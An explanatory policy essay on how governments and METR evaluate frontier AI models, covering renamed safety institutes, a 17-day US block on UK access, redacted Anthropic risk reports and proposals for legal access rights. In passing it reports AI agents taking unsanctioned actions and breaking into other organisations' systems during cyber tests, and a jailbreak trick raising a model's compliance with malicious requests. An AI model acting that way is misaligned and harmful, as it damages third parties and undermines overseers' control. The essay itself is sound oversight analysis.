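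In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the US government had come to dislike, and describes a narrower task. That task is similar to the work of the seismologists in Geneva, who agreed on how to measure explosions and left the conclusions to governments.

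### New names in London and Washington

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government had also said in its announcement that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech.

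The AI Security Institute's work on AI control seems to have continued after the institute was renamed. In October 2025 a minister listed its research subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). It also still studies how chatbots persuade people, which is only partly a security question. The new name mostly served to show the public, and Washington, which risks the government cared about.

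The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with developers, but Lutnick also told it to look for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. It therefore had to evaluate American companies' models while defending those companies' interests abroad.

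In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that one of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anyone can check the DeepSeek result, because the company publishes its models. But government scientists can work for one side even when their measurements are accurate. The choice to evaluate DeepSeek was more clearly political than the result, and Lutnick cited the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

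The center may have changed its name again. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) mentions a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be the same body.

### What evaluators need from a developer

Outsiders can study a released chatbot by typing questions into it, but they need more help to judge whether its developer could lose control of it.

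| Evaluators need | What it lets them do | What the developer can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Find dangers before the public or attackers can use the model | Later versions, and models that only its own staff use |
| Internal records | Check past incidents, training methods and monitoring | Records that evaluators do not know to ask for |
| Computing power and technical help | Run long tests, including on versions without safeguards | Extra runs, or the unprotected version |
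| Permission to publish | Let others check the conclusions | The evidence behind an unwelcome finding |

Even a rich institute usually depends on developers for the computing power to test closed models. Developers rarely hand these models over, so the tests run on the developer's machines or through a connection the developer controls. Buying more chips doesn't help a government test a model it isn't allowed to copy.

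Evaluators can also create risks. In 2026 the British institute reported that an AI agent took unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to ask how testers will contain a dangerous model, although they could also use the question to delay a test they don't want.

### Seventeen days in the autumn of 2026

Britain's institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that MPs were concerned about claims that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, despite what companies had agreed at Bletchley. Access then improved, and by April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a parliamentary debate in May, the institute was praised for having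 "engaged with" all the frontier companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a full test to a few meetings.

In September 2026 the institute lost access to new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing Politico, write that the White House had asked the companies to wait until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House backed down after 17 days. Butcher (2026) called this a big win for Britain in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

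The delay was short, but it showed that a government can control an ally's research without interfering with the ally's scientists or budget, if the companies cooperate. This was easier because access was voluntary, so OpenAI and Anthropic broke no British law by agreeing. MPs had already warned in July that American restrictions could cut off British scientists' access to AI and other technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). If this can happen between close allies, a joint institute that included China could face much worse disruption.

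### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and checks developers' claims about them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller, private version. The resulting reviews show how much a company can affect an outside judgement without changing the conclusions.

The first came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples included only in the private version also made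 them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and points of method after hearing from the company. Readers got the full critical verdict, but they could not examine the examples of weak monitoring and had to trust the reviewers' reading of them.

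By then Anthropic had agreed to better terms for later work. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). It also gave up its veto over publication but could still remove confidential information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and say whether its findings depended on it.

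METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that would help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

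The redactions matter because the public and private accounts differed. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions may be accurate, but the public one sounds far more certain that the figure was below two.

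The factor of two mattered because of the thresholds Anthropic uses to decide when automated research calls for more caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since its previous report. A company that can revise its own thresholds has less need to interfere with the evaluators who check whether it has crossed them.

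METR's access has still been useful to the public. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that its staff found a fourth in August while assembling records to share with METR. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, so METR's request for records exposed a gap in the company's own investigation. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

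### Where the researchers and the money are

Evaluators depend on companies partly because companies dominate the field. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (*Science*, 2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021, about as much as Google's subsidiary DeepMind alone had spent in 2019.

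Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. The index uses a different definition from the 2023 paper, so their figures don't form a single trend. Universities still published more of the most highly cited papers, so outsiders can have ideas about AI control, but they mostly cannot test them on the newest models without a company's help.

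Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector. Many people with the right experience come from frontier companies and may return to them. Geoffrey Irving, for example, came from Google DeepMind to lead the institute's research in 2024. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. Such links spread knowledge in both directions, but they also give scientists a reason not to offend a future employer or partner.

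This problem has arisen more openly at ARIA, another British research agency, which invests public money in ambitious research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, planned to stay on after taking a senior role at Anthropic. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee chair Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by stepping out of particular decisions.

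### Would evaluators be better off without access?

A sceptic would say that evaluators who work inside a company, on terms the company can change, will gradually come to see its risks as the company does. Even if they hide nothing, they may choose questions the company is willing to answer, or give it the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

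Evaluators who refused company access would avoid this, but they would know much less. They could still learn about some dangers by testing open models, but a few months late. The British institute found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Evaluators without company access could not study internal records, and would have learned about the autumn's research speed-up only from Anthropic's rounded public statement.

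The reply is stronger, at least for now. METR criticised Anthropic's methods while it still wanted access, and the British institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. No public evidence shows that either softened a conclusion to please a company. But outsiders would rarely see such evidence, and one evaluator's good record does little to protect the next from pressure. The terms of access need to protect evaluators well enough that the public does not have to rely on their courage.

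METR's right to disclose redactions is an example of a safeguard that takes little effort. Readers who know that a conclusion rests on hidden evidence can treat it with caution. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, also discussed what Anthropic left out of its public version. A stronger arrangement would let a second evaluator, not chosen by the company, read the hidden evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion.

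### Replacing goodwill with law

In January 2025 the British government agreed that it needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult soon on binding rules for the most powerful developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Nearly two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legal framework for frontier AI safety. The MPs praised the institute but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

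The committee identified ten gaps in British law. Among other things, there are no legal powers to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. In September Parliament's human rights committee had asked for a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The institute has been more cautious. In October it said it wanted to help the industry improve its standards and was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. This may be sensible, since the institute needs the companies' cooperation, but that need also makes it a poor judge of whether cooperation is enough.

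The institute was more open about the danger. On 29 November its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who published the letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read these passages to MPs and set out four principles. One was that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside their laboratories. Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, then raised Anthropic's redactions. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading laboratories,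 including Anthropic, and that some wanted intervention.

Other governments have already put some of this into law. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents about general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluators with this power don't depend on a company's goodwill for access. But the Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market, so it is less useful for a model that only the developer's own staff use.

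California's 2025 law relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The law does not give the state power to test models, and it lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. It would be more useful for investigating an incident than for evaluating models beforehand. A federal law could replace such rules with weaker ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was stronger than an existing proposal in some respects, but would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than nothing.

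A legal right of access also has drawbacks. Companies that now send engineers to help the British institute might do only what the law required, and a model's weaknesses are hard to find without that help. Parliament would also have to pay for more specialists, since a right to records is of little use to people who cannot interpret them. On balance, a legal minimum still looks better, because every company would have to provide some access and could still offer more.

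British law would have limited reach in any case. The business committee acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. It is now collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, and hopes Britain can secure one during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. Without a convention, Britain could threaten to fine an American developer that withheld a model or bar its products from the British market. If the White House again asked companies to withhold a model, they would have to disobey one government or the other.
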